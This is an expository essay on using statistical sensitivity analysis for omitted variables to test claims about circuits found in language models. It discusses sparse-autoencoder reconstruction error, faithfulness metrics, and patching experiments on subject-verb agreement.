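# Sensitivity analysis for omitted variables in claims about neural-network circuits

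## What a circuit claim says and what it leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers in the field often report a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form after a plural subject. A circuit leaves out the rest of the network, and the tools for finding circuits lose further information because they describe the network's internal values only approximately.

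Epidemiologists and econometricians can rarely measure everything that affects a patient's health or a worker's wage, so they developed sensitivity analysis for omitted variables, a set of methods for computing how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Whether those methods could also work for claims about neural-network circuits depends on exactly what those claims assert.

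### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual entries in that list, called neurons, seldom have a single clear meaning, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that they can each interpret as one concept.

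To find features they train a *dictionary*, a second and much simpler model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its decomposition of an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature vᵢ is a fixed unit vector. The nonnegative number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on input x. "Sparse" means that nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one input. The vector b is constant. The last term, ε(x), is the *reconstruction error*, which is the true activation minus the dictionary's approximation of it.

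Even careful training leaves some error, because the training objective penalises feature activity as well as error, so a dictionary gives up some accuracy to stay sparse. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. In the 2024 version of their paper, they still put the errors at 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

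A reconstruction error that accounts for a small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the next layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary has one active feature, the direction (1, 0), at strength 2.8, with b = 0. The reconstruction is (2.8, 0) and the error is (0.2, 1), which has about a tenth of the activation's squared length. If the next layer computes the first coordinate plus ten times the second, it gets 13 from the true activation but only 2.8 from the reconstruction, so the error contributes 10.2 of the 13. We would have to measure real networks to know how often this happens.

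A *transcoder* is a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, again as a sparse sum of features. The formula has the same form, with the layer's true output on the left and feature strengths computed from the layer's input on the right. The error is now the part of the layer's computation that the features don't reproduce, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it is the content of an activation that they don't describe.

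### A circuit for verb agreement

A competent model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The teachers". We can score this preference with m, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

Researchers test whether an internal value matters to m by overwriting it. In *patching*, they run the model on "The teacher", replace one value, such as the strength of one feature, with the value it takes on "The teachers", and let the rest of the computation continue. If m rises sharply, the model was using that value to choose the verb. In *ablation*, they replace the value with a neutral one, either zero or its average over a set of sentences.

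Marks and colleagues treated every feature and every reconstruction error, at every token position, as a node in one graph. Patching each node separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each node's effect from gradients. They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then filtered the connections between nodes in the same way. The remaining nodes and connections made up the circuit.

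The standard check on a circuit is its *faithfulness*. One ablates everything outside the circuit C, records the average score m(C), and compares it with the score of the full network and with the score when everything is ablated:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

If, again with invented numbers, the full network scores 3.0, the fully ablated network 0.2 and the circuit alone 2.44, then F = (2.44 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.24 / 2.8 = 0.8. The circuit keeps 80 per cent of the full network's performance above the ablated baseline.

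Real circuits can score much lower. Marks and colleagues described an 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where a singular noun stands between the plural subject and its verb. They interpret it as having two pathways. In one, features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that mark the clause's boundaries carry the number information to its end. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, the same as that of a 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. The researchers kept both circuits small so that they could label the nodes by hand. On their agreement tasks, about 500 nodes were enough to keep most of Gemma's performance. All these scores cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words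 from the sentences used to find the circuit.

The *remainder* is everything the claimed circuit leaves out. It includes the features that fell below the threshold and whatever the method held fixed, which in some methods means the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It also includes the reconstruction errors, even though Marks and colleagues keep an error in their circuit if its effect is large enough. Such an error becomes an *error node*, a single part without a label. Its contribution to the behaviour counts toward the faithfulness score, but is still missing from the explanation because nobody can say what it consists of.

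A high faithfulness score does not settle whether the remainder matters, for two reasons. First, the score depends on how one ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that existing measures are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the procedure, so a score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit. Second, when a circuit includes error nodes, a score near 1 does not show how much of the circuit's performance comes from the labelled features.

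The reverse test is more informative. Marks and colleagues also ablated the circuit and kept everything else. Removing a few nodes destroyed performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. This is good evidence that the remainder cannot do the task alone. But the remainder could still amplify or cancel what the labelled features do when both are present, and researchers would then credit those features with the wrong effect size.

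### Omitted variables

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether programming language affects code quality. Skilled programmers write better code, and they may also prefer certain languages. If the analyst compares languages without measuring skill, they will attribute part of the effect of skill to the language. This is omitted-variable bias. The example comes from *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (Furia and Torkar, 2025).

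They put numbers on it with 105 software projects, 45 in Java and 60 in Python, taking as quality the share of code changes not flagged as introducing a bug. Without skill in the analysis, Python came out worse by 0.052, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.094 to −0.010. With skill included the difference shrank to 0.012 and the interval ran from −0.035 to 0.011, so the data no longer showed that the language mattered at all. (Their measure of skill also comes from the share of bug-free changes, so it overlaps with the outcome. They offer the case as a demonstration and make no general claim about the two languages.)

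Omitting a variable biases the estimate only if the variable influences both the cause and the outcome. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.40, Furia and Torkar left out a variable that influenced both, and the estimate was 0.54. When the variable influenced only the outcome, leaving it out made the data noisier, but the estimate stayed at 0.40. In the first case, collecting more data only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate.

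*Causal sufficiency*, the assumption that no common cause of the variables under study is missing from the analysis, rules out such cases. Researchers who work with observational data need this assumption, or something close to it, but the data cannot confirm it.

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption with a calculation. The analyst picks a *sensitivity parameter*, which represents the omitted variable's assumed strength, and finds the *tipping point*, the smallest value at which the conclusion no longer holds. In the programming case, Furia and Torkar assumed that the two groups of programmers differed in skill by about 1.5 standard deviations. Skill would then need to shift quality, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 per standard deviation to bring the estimate of −0.052 to zero. An effect that small is plausible, so the unadjusted estimate deserves little trust.

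The calculation gives only the required strength. Someone who knows the subject must then judge whether an omitted variable could be that strong, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, stress in their review of open problems in causal inference. The best-known success is the argument of 1959 that a hidden gene could not plausibly explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. The same review concedes that empirical researchers have not yet widely adopted these methods, even in the fields that invented them. (Variance-based, or Sobol, sensitivity analysis is a different technique: it divides the variation in a model's output among inputs the analyst already has.)

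### From unmeasured causes to unexplained activations

In a circuit claim, the labelled features are the supposed causes, the score m is the outcome, and the remainder is the omitted variable. A researcher who presents a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour assumes that nothing in the remainder would change that explanation.

Researchers seldom state that assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. An extension to 30 papers also found none, but the coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers by hand and do not claim that the sample represents the field. Their list of unstated assumptions is useful regardless of the counts. It includes "circuit completeness", that the chosen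 components account for all causal pathways, and "feature completeness", that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. For each core assumption, they ask researchers to supply a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it. They do not say which sensitivity analysis to use.

Statisticians have several ways to assess how strongly an omitted variable could affect a conclusion. Some bounds use partial R², the share of the still unexplained variance that one further variable explains, and the robustness value summarizes such a bound in a single number. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an omitted variable must have with both cause and outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio. Rosenbaum's Γ limits how far a hidden difference may shift the odds that one member of a matched pair, rather than the other, received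 the treatment. Some of these measures might help assess how strong the effect of the parts left out of a circuit would have to be to overturn a claim about it. However, no published study appears to have applied E-values, robustness values or Rosenbaum's Γ to a circuit, so their use there is still a proposal.

There are two obvious reasons to doubt that sensitivity analysis for omitted variables suits circuit claims. First, patching is an experiment. The researcher sets the value, so no hidden common cause can affect both that value and the output, and the skill problem does not arise in its original form. But researchers usually claim more than the effect of a single patch. They claim that these parts account for the behaviour on ordinary inputs, and the remainder can still make that false. Second, a reconstruction error is not unmeasured in the way skill is. Anyone with the network and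 the dictionary can compute the error vector exactly for any input, though they lack a description of it. A bound on an imagined variable would be a poor substitute for direct measurement where measurement can answer the question.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) comes close to the proposal. They note that researchers often select features by how they vary with a behaviour across prompts, and then use them for interventions. They derive an exact expression for the gap between the change a regression predicts and the first-order effect of the intervention. One of its three terms is an omitted-variable term, which they can compute from the network's gradients and so do not need to bound. The gap is large in practice. When they ablated single features that had some effect, the regression predicted the right direction in 17 to 35 per cent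 of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for the gradients.

Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, study text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. In their example, an analyst asks whether the politeness of a reply to an online post is related to the votes it receives, after accounting for the post's content. If the post's embedding captures its topic but loses its opinion, and the opinion affects both politeness and votes, the analyst will find a relation where none exists. Thams and Lundborg treat the lost information as an omitted variable and bound the resulting bias with two partial R² values. This is the nearest model for what a dictionary loses, although they study a statistical test, not a mechanism.

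The closest use of E-values concerns prompts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They used risk ratios to measure how much surface cues, such as which river the question names first, affected the chance of a correct answer. They balanced the cues they knew about against one another and used E-values for those they had not measured.

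Statistical work on circuits has mostly dealt with sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) shows that the measured effect of a component varies a great deal from one input to the next, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) supplies confidence intervals for claims about interventions on circuits. These intervals account for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of inputs, but not for causes omitted from the analysis.

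## Stating the claim so that an omitted variable could overturn it

"These features do the task" is too vague for a sensitivity analysis. A conclusion needs a quantity and a threshold to have a tipping point, and the researcher also has to say which prompts the quantity is averaged over. It is best to make these choices before the experiment, because someone who knows the result can pick a threshold that it passes.

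### The plural-subject feature

Suppose a dictionary has a feature P that is active on plural subject nouns, such as "teachers" in "The teachers in the park". The claim is that P sets the verb's grammatical number. The score is again m, the plural verb's logit minus the singular verb's, which researchers usually call the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into log-probabilities by subtracting the same constant from each.

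Each plural prompt has a singular partner that differs only in the subject noun. All numbers for P, here and later, are illustrative. Suppose m averages 3.0 on the plural prompts and −2.0 on their singular partners, so changing the noun moves m by 5.0. We then rerun each plural prompt with P set to the strength it has on the singular partner. If average m drops to −0.5, changing P alone has moved m by 3.5, which is 70 per cent of 5.0.

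Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe real counterparts of P, the "plural matrix subject" features in Pythia-70M. When they removed plural features like these from the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs. They report similar results in two larger models. They also found that the model uses more features to mark a noun as plural than affect the verb, so finding that a feature is active on plural subjects is poor evidence that it affects agreement.

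In causal analysis, the 3.5 is called an indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used that term for the part of an input's effect that passes through a chosen component, and "direct effect" for the part that passes through the rest of the model. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied the same idea to verb agreement, with a change to the sentence as the treatment. A circuit claim is a mediation claim of this kind, in which the circuit carries the effect of the noun's number on the verb.

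The effects of P and of everything else need not add up to the total effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that only linear models guarantee that they do. If P carries 70 per cent, the rest need not carry 30. For example, each might move m by 3.5 when changed alone, while changing both together moves it by only 5.0.

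### Three claims and their thresholds

Researchers who say that P sets verb number could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What would overturn it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P carries at least half of the effect | A corrected share below 50 per cent | The remainder is responsible for more than 1.0 of the 3.5 |
| P pushes the model towards the plural verb | A corrected effect of zero or less | The remainder is responsible for all of the 3.5 |
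| No rival path carries more than P | A path outside the claim with a larger effect than P's | A rival moves m by more than 3.5, or by less if P's own effect is overstated |

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) come close to stating a share claim in full. They studied prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B and traced subject-verb agreement to 18 neurons and one attention head, a unit that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Swapping the noun moved the average preference for the original verb from 3.48 to −3.48, a shift of 6.96. Swapping only the circuit's values moved it to −2.29, a shift of 5.77, or 83 per cent of the full shift. They call this share the circuit's sufficiency. To measure necessity, they replaced the circuit's values with averages, and the preference fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss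 of 78 per cent.

Elsewhere, the same study requires at least 50 per cent on both measures when counting how many neurons agreement needs. That threshold is a natural one for sufficiency, because at 50 per cent the swap brings the average preference exactly to zero. To overturn the sufficiency claim, the remainder would have to account for 2.29 of the 5.77. For necessity, 50 per cent corresponds to a preference of 1.74, and an error of 0.98 would be enough to overturn the claim, so each measure needs its own tipping point.

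A share also needs a stated total that it is a share of. Yao and colleagues restricted their circuit to a "scope", the one head and certain layers at the subject and at the point of prediction. Swapping the whole scope gives 88 per cent of the full effect. The circuit carries 83 per cent of the full effect, or about 94 per cent of what the scope carries. Something left out of the scope could overturn a claim about the full effect without affecting the claim about the scope.

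The sign claim is the hardest to overturn by this arithmetic, but Guo and colleagues' regressions showed that it is not safe when the only evidence is recorded activations. The researcher should also say which edit the sign refers to. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that singular features controlled the verb less well than plural ones, and they infer that Pythia-70M marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. "Removing P lowers m" could then be true while "adding a singular feature lowers m" is nearly false.

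A rival claim must list the rivals. Everything outside P might easily carry more than P when added together, so a fair comparison would be with paths of similar size. Yao and colleagues found that in the final version of Pythia-1B, one head, L13 H7, had a sufficiency of 68 per cent by itself, and L15 H2 was a weaker second channel. Early in training, L15 H2 and a third head had carried almost the whole signal. The model already handled verb agreement well at that stage, so a rival claim can become false during training while the behaviour looks the same. A rival can also be inside an error node, and comparing P only with other labelled features would never reveal it.

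### Which quantities the evidence can settle

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask interpretability researchers to name their *estimand*, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly, and then ask whether it is *identifiable*. Hypotheses that we cannot distinguish with the available experiments form an equivalence class. If the estimand has the same value for every hypothesis in the class, we can determine it from those experiments. If its value varies within the class, more data of the same kind will not help. Sensitivity analysis is useful in the second case because it shows how the estimand changes as the hypothesized remainder goes from negligible to strong.

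Recorded activations show only that P is correlated with plural verbs. As Joshi and colleagues note for a similar case, an earlier concept that affects both would produce the same pattern. Patching shows that changing P changes m on average over the tested prompts, but not that P is the only path, since another set of parts might have passed the same test. Lin and Liu make this point with the phrase "Validation is not identification," meaning that a high score on an intervention test does not by itself show why the intervention worked.

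Researchers' wording often blurs these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the count reflects ambiguous wording more than mistaken findings.

They also hold that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input, and that patching cannot support such a claim without a structural model specifying what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a network whose weights are known. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, treats the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. The network repeats the same computation when given the same prompt, so rerunning it with one value changed gives the output that change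 would have produced. It is harder to tell whether the researcher changed only "plural subject".

### Three roles for the remainder

The right bound depends on how the remainder is connected to P and to the verb. Suppose an earlier layer contains an unlabelled direction that is active whenever a sentence mentions several people. If it raises P and also raises m by another route, it is a common cause, and P will look more influential in recorded activations than it is. This is the same problem as with programmers' skill. The bound then needs two parameters, one for the omitted variable's link to P and one for its link to m. Partial R² bounds and E-values both have this form.

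The remainder can also be an unlisted step on the path from P to the verb, such as a reconstruction error in a later layer. In that case P's total effect, its sign and its 70 per cent share are all correct, but the claim that P works through the labelled features further along the circuit fails. Adjusting for the later error as if it were a common cause would wrongly subtract part of the effect under study. Instead, we need a limit on how much of P's effect passes through the unlisted step. Yao and colleagues measured something similar for neurons and heads. They changed a neuron, then changed it again while holding a head's contribution fixed, and attributed the lost effect to the route through that head.

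*RelP* (2025), which tests a gradient-based method for finding circuits, gives some reason to expect steps of this kind. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers, severely disrupted verb agreement, while removing the errors from the other parts of each layer disrupted it less. The residual-stream errors might be steps on the labelled features' paths, but they could also produce this result by affecting the verb independently of those features.

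A parallel cause affects the verb independently of P. If it only adds to m, it doesn't bias the estimate of P's effect, like the variable in Furia and Torkar's simulation that influenced only the outcome. It can still overturn the rival claim, and a bound for that claim needs just one parameter, the most the parallel cause could change m. A backup cause, which becomes active only when P is disabled, needs a different bound because its effect depends on P.

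The error's position in the network limits the roles it can play. An error in an earlier layer can be a common cause of P and the verb. An error in a later layer cannot affect P, but it can be a step on the path from P to the verb or a parallel cause. When the error is at the same layer and token as P, the dictionary derives both the error and P's strength from a single activation, so the two tend to vary together although neither causes the other. In a regression on recorded activations, omitting this error biases the estimate much as omitting a common cause would. In a patching experiment, the same error is a parallel cause that the patch leaves unchanged.

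### What an intervention removes and what it leaves

Patching P removes ordinary confounding because the researcher sets P's value. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) state the general rule in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Each variable has a probability distribution conditional on its direct causes. Manipulating a variable replaces its distribution with one the experimenter chooses and leaves the other variables' conditional distributions unchanged. A former common cause of P and the verb can therefore still affect the verb, but no longer affects P.

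The rule assumes that it doesn't matter how the experimenter sets the variable, and Spirtes and Scheines show how that assumption can fail. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person with medium total cholesterol has a 0.8 probability of heart disease if their LDL is high and their HDL is low, but a 0.1 probability if the levels are reversed. Setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore an ambiguous manipulation. A randomised trial would produce one estimate and would not reveal that another diet could have produced a very different one. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), real diet experiments reached conflicting conclusions about total cholesterol.

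A patch looks more precise than a diet. If P has direction v, changing its strength from f to f′ turns the activation x into

x′ = x + (f′ − f)v

and leaves every other feature and the reconstruction error unchanged. But the claim is about plural subjects, and v may not point only at that concept. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.3 with an unlabelled direction that tracks whether any plural noun is nearby. Lowering P by 4 units moves the activation 1.2 units back along that second direction. If m falls by 1 per unit, then 1.2 of the 3.5 belongs to the wrong concept. The plural-subject effect is 2.3, or 46 per cent of the total, and the share claim fails.

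Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative answer in such cases is the whole range of effects that the different manipulations could produce. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how each high-level intervention is carried out at the lower level. For P, a researcher could repeat the patch with directions from separately trained dictionaries, or take the singular value from different prompts. If the results agreed, that would suggest the ambiguity is harmless, as in a second version of the cholesterol example, where medium total cholesterol gives a probability of 0.3 however a person reaches it.

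The frozen error causes a different problem. After the patch, P has a value from "The teacher" while the error still has its value from "The teachers", and these two values may never occur together in ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason to expect such mismatches. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining one point's first coordinate with another point's second can produce a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also reports tests of three common intervention methods on real models, all of which moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

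In one of their constructed examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and a positive score means A. They take a class-B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), and add the average difference between the classes, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5, so the network now chooses A. The entire increase comes from a unit that never fires on natural inputs of either class, and it disappears when the activation is moved back into the region of natural class-A activations. The experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

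Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. If the activation has strayed in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output, the change is harmless to a claim about that output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, automates this distinction. It measures how far a patched activation lies from natural ones in units of their spread (the Mahalanobis distance) and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmful if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores, and harmless otherwise. This is only a rough screen, since a patch can have a large effect for legitimate reasons. The default cut-off is also too low for long activation vectors. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the average squared distance is d, so in 512 dimensions an ordinary activation lies about 22.6 away.

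The experiment also covers only the prompts that the researcher sampled. Yao and colleagues found their circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase and then tested it on others. Its sufficiency and necessity were 80 and 76 per cent on sentences with an object relative clause between subject and verb, 82 and 73 per cent on natural sentences from Wikipedia, and 78 and 67 per cent on simple sentences with nothing in between. This is good evidence that the result extends beyond the original template, but the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. A claim about "subject-verb agreement" includes those sentences, unlike a claim limited to the tested templates.

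### If every activation can be recorded

Researchers can compute reconstruction errors exactly and patch them, so one might object that they never need a bound.

The objection is correct for some claims. "Setting P to its singular value lowers m by 3.5 on these 192 prompts" needs no bound, because the experiment measures that quantity directly. A claim about how much m changes on those prompts when the researcher removes the entire error doesn't need one either.

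The objection fails for claims about plural subjects in general. To attribute the 3.5 to P, the researcher has to know whether part of the unlabelled error also represents the plural subject, and whether that part would change along with P in ordinary text. The researcher can't learn either from recording the error vector. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. An experimenter with complete recordings can still miss the difference if they haven't yet thought of the right test.

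The recordings also come from particular prompts, and a new sentence produces a new error, which could have a larger effect on m. A bound can start from what the researcher has measured. Suppose the researcher repeats the patch on P with errors from other sampled prompts, and P's effect never falls below 2.7. The share claim holds, because 2.7 is more than half of 5.0. But those errors reduced the effect by at most 0.8, and a reduction of 1.0 would bring it to the threshold. An error a quarter stronger than the worst one in the sample could therefore overturn the claim, so it is fragile for any wider set of sentences in which such errors are plausible.

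## Measuring what the reconstruction error does

Reconstruction errors are the easiest part of the remainder to measure. A researcher can compute their size, delete them, swap them between prompts, or delete them and then restore the labelled features they may have helped produce. These procedures measure different things and can lead to very different conclusions about how much the errors matter.

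### Unexplained variance

Researchers most often report the share of variance that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and that share is still considerable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on models built by their company, Anthropic. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For a small 18-layer research model, a dictionary with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5 per cent. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training the same kind of dictionary, and their dictionaries for the small open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

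As the invented activation (3, 1) showed, an error with a small share of the variance can dominate the next layer's result. Low unexplained variance also doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports that, for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but dictionaries trained from different random seeds kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs.

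A more direct test is to replace the true activation with the reconstruction, which deletes the error, and measure how much the network's predictions worsen. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", the share of the gap in loss between the ablated and intact networks that the reconstruction closes. This gap is usually huge, so a high score is easy to get. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 2.0, the ablated one 12.0, and the one running on reconstructions 2.8. The reconstruction recovers 92 per cent of the gap even though its loss is 40 per cent higher than the intact network's.

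The damage from reconstruction error also has to be compared with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In 2024, a researcher replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the true activation. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, which suggested that dictionary errors fall in unusually harmful directions. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the difference disappeared in follow-up work with a better baseline, which moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations.

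The likely explanation is that a random vector in hundreds of dimensions points mostly in directions where activations hardly vary and the network is not very sensitive. If so, the reconstruction errors are about as disruptive as any natural change of the same size. A sensitivity analysis that used random vectors to estimate the possible effect of an unseen error of a given length would give an answer several times too low.

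### Deleting the error nodes

Marks and colleagues varied their threshold to get circuits of many sizes for four kinds of agreement sentence in Pythia-70M. They measured faithfulness with all the error nodes available, then with none, and then with only the attention and MLP errors removed. (The MLP is the part of each layer that processes every token separately.) With all the errors available, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. As in the *RelP* tests, removing the residual-stream errors did much more harm than removing the others. It also lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

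These deletions differ greatly in size. A feature node is a single number, while a residual-stream error in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers containing whatever the dictionary missed in the running total of all earlier layers. An attention or MLP error covers one layer's contribution. Some of the difference in damage must come from removing more of the activation. Marks and colleagues also noticed that circuits built from better dictionaries attributed a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes. We would expect this if the errors contained features that a better dictionary learns.

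In 2025, another group repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". In results they described as preliminary, they found the same ordering, with residual-stream errors mattering far more than the others. They then deleted the residual-stream errors in a few adjacent layers at a time. Faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1 when the deleted errors were before layer 10. Deleting all the errors from layer 11 to layer 18 lowered it to about 0.3.

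They also found that deleting the errors from eight adjacent layers hurt the model more than deleting the most important features from the same layers, even though the features had the larger total effect according to gradient estimates made one node at a time. A researcher who adds up the separate effects of the error nodes can therefore badly underestimate their combined effect. One possible reason is self-repair, in which other components partly make up for a missing one. They have less scope to do so when a whole series of components is missing.

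The measured effect also depends on what value replaces the error. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the test sentences, such as the fact that the third word is always a noun, while zero ablation removes that as well. In Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation of the errors reduced faithfulness more than mean ablation did, but for features the choice made little difference. This is rough evidence that the errors contain information common to all the sentences in the task. Such information would not distinguish a plural subject from a singular one, but the model may be unable to use the subject's number without it.

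### Outliers in the faithfulness ratio

The Gemma group's first faithfulness scores were misleading because the group computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios. On prompts where the full model barely preferred the correct verb, its score was close to the fully ablated model's, so the denominator was near zero and the ratio could take almost any value. This problem was unrelated to reconstruction error.

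In an invented example with ten prompts, one such prompt raises the mean of the per-prompt faithfulness ratios from 0.5 to 0.95. On the other nine, the full model scores 5, the ablated model 0 and the circuit 2.5, so faithfulness is 0.5 each time. On the tenth, the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, so faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.4) / (0.5 − 0.4) = 5. Averaging the scores before dividing, as in Marks and colleagues' formula, gives 2.30 / 4.51, or 0.51.

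The group dealt with the problem by keeping only prompts on which the full model's score exceeded 4. That left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts, and the mean faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Few individual prompts scored near this new average, because the circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others. A sensitivity analysis of the average would miss that, on about half of these prompts, something outside the circuit was already strong enough to overturn the claim.

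The filter also narrows the claim, because it removes the two thirds of prompts on which a small disturbance could most easily change the verb. Part of the fall from 0.833 to 0.526 could come from this change in the sample. Dividing average scores would have avoided the unstable ratios without discarding any prompts.

### Swapping errors between prompts

Deleting an error shows that the network depends on something in that vector, but that may have nothing to do with grammatical number. Patching is more specific. If an error is the same on "The teacher" and "The teachers", deleting it might ruin the model's predictions, but swapping it between the two prompts changes nothing. So if patching an error moves m, the error must differ between the singular and plural prompts in a way that affects the verb.

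In Gemma-2-2B, the errors did differ in this way. Patching in errors from the prompt with the other subject number generally pushed the model towards the verb form for that number, though patching the layer 24 error had the opposite effect. The strongest effects were at "that" and at the last word, "hate". For residual-stream errors, gradient estimates agreed closely with actual patching, so the method that needs less compute was adequate in this case.

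The errors might contain only leftovers of a labelled plural feature, rather than an unlabelled one. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, the public set of dictionaries they used, are about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. Suppose P's true strength is 4 on a plural prompt and 0 on its singular partner, and the dictionary gives 3.6 on the plural prompt. The error on that prompt then contains 0.4 units of P, and patching it moves m in the expected direction. The right correction is to raise the estimate of P's effect, whereas an unlabelled rival would weaken a claim that P is the main path. A researcher can check for leftovers of P by measuring how far the difference between the errors on the two prompts points along P's direction.

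### Restoring features after deleting the errors

The Gemma group suspected that the errors in earlier layers were intermediate steps in computing a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. If so, supplying the finished feature should make the errors unnecessary. They replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness dropped to 0.13. They then restored selected features to their values in the intact model.

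The one feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Much of what the errors contribute to the verb can apparently pass through labelled features in those two layers.

This is relevant to whether an early error is a common cause of P and the verb. For that, the error would also have to affect the verb by a route that avoids P. The missing 0.15 to 0.25 is the most obvious place to look for such a route, though it could also be due to features that the group did not restore.

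The group recognised that the experiment could refute their hypothesis more easily than confirm it. The restored values come from an intact run, so they already contain the subject's number, which determines the correct verb form. If the network has two redundant routes to the verb, repairing one could bring the score back even if the errors normally act through the other. The result also depended on the ablation method. Restoration worked better when the group set the errors to zero, and restoring 100 features from layers 16 to 19 then brought faithfulness to 1.0. They found this hard to explain, since zero ablation should take the network further from its normal activity.

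### Missing features or the dictionary's own mistakes

The reconstruction error counts as an omitted variable only if it contains something that the network computed and the dictionary failed to describe. The error could instead come from a mistake in the dictionary's output. Suppose the dictionary adds a past-tense feature at strength 1 to an activation with no past-tense content. The error then contains −1 unit of the same direction, which cancels the addition. If a researcher deletes the error, the network receives a false past-tense signal and may do worse, even though the list of features leaves out nothing that the network computed. Statisticians would call this measurement error in the labelled features, and a bound for an omitted common cause does not describe it.

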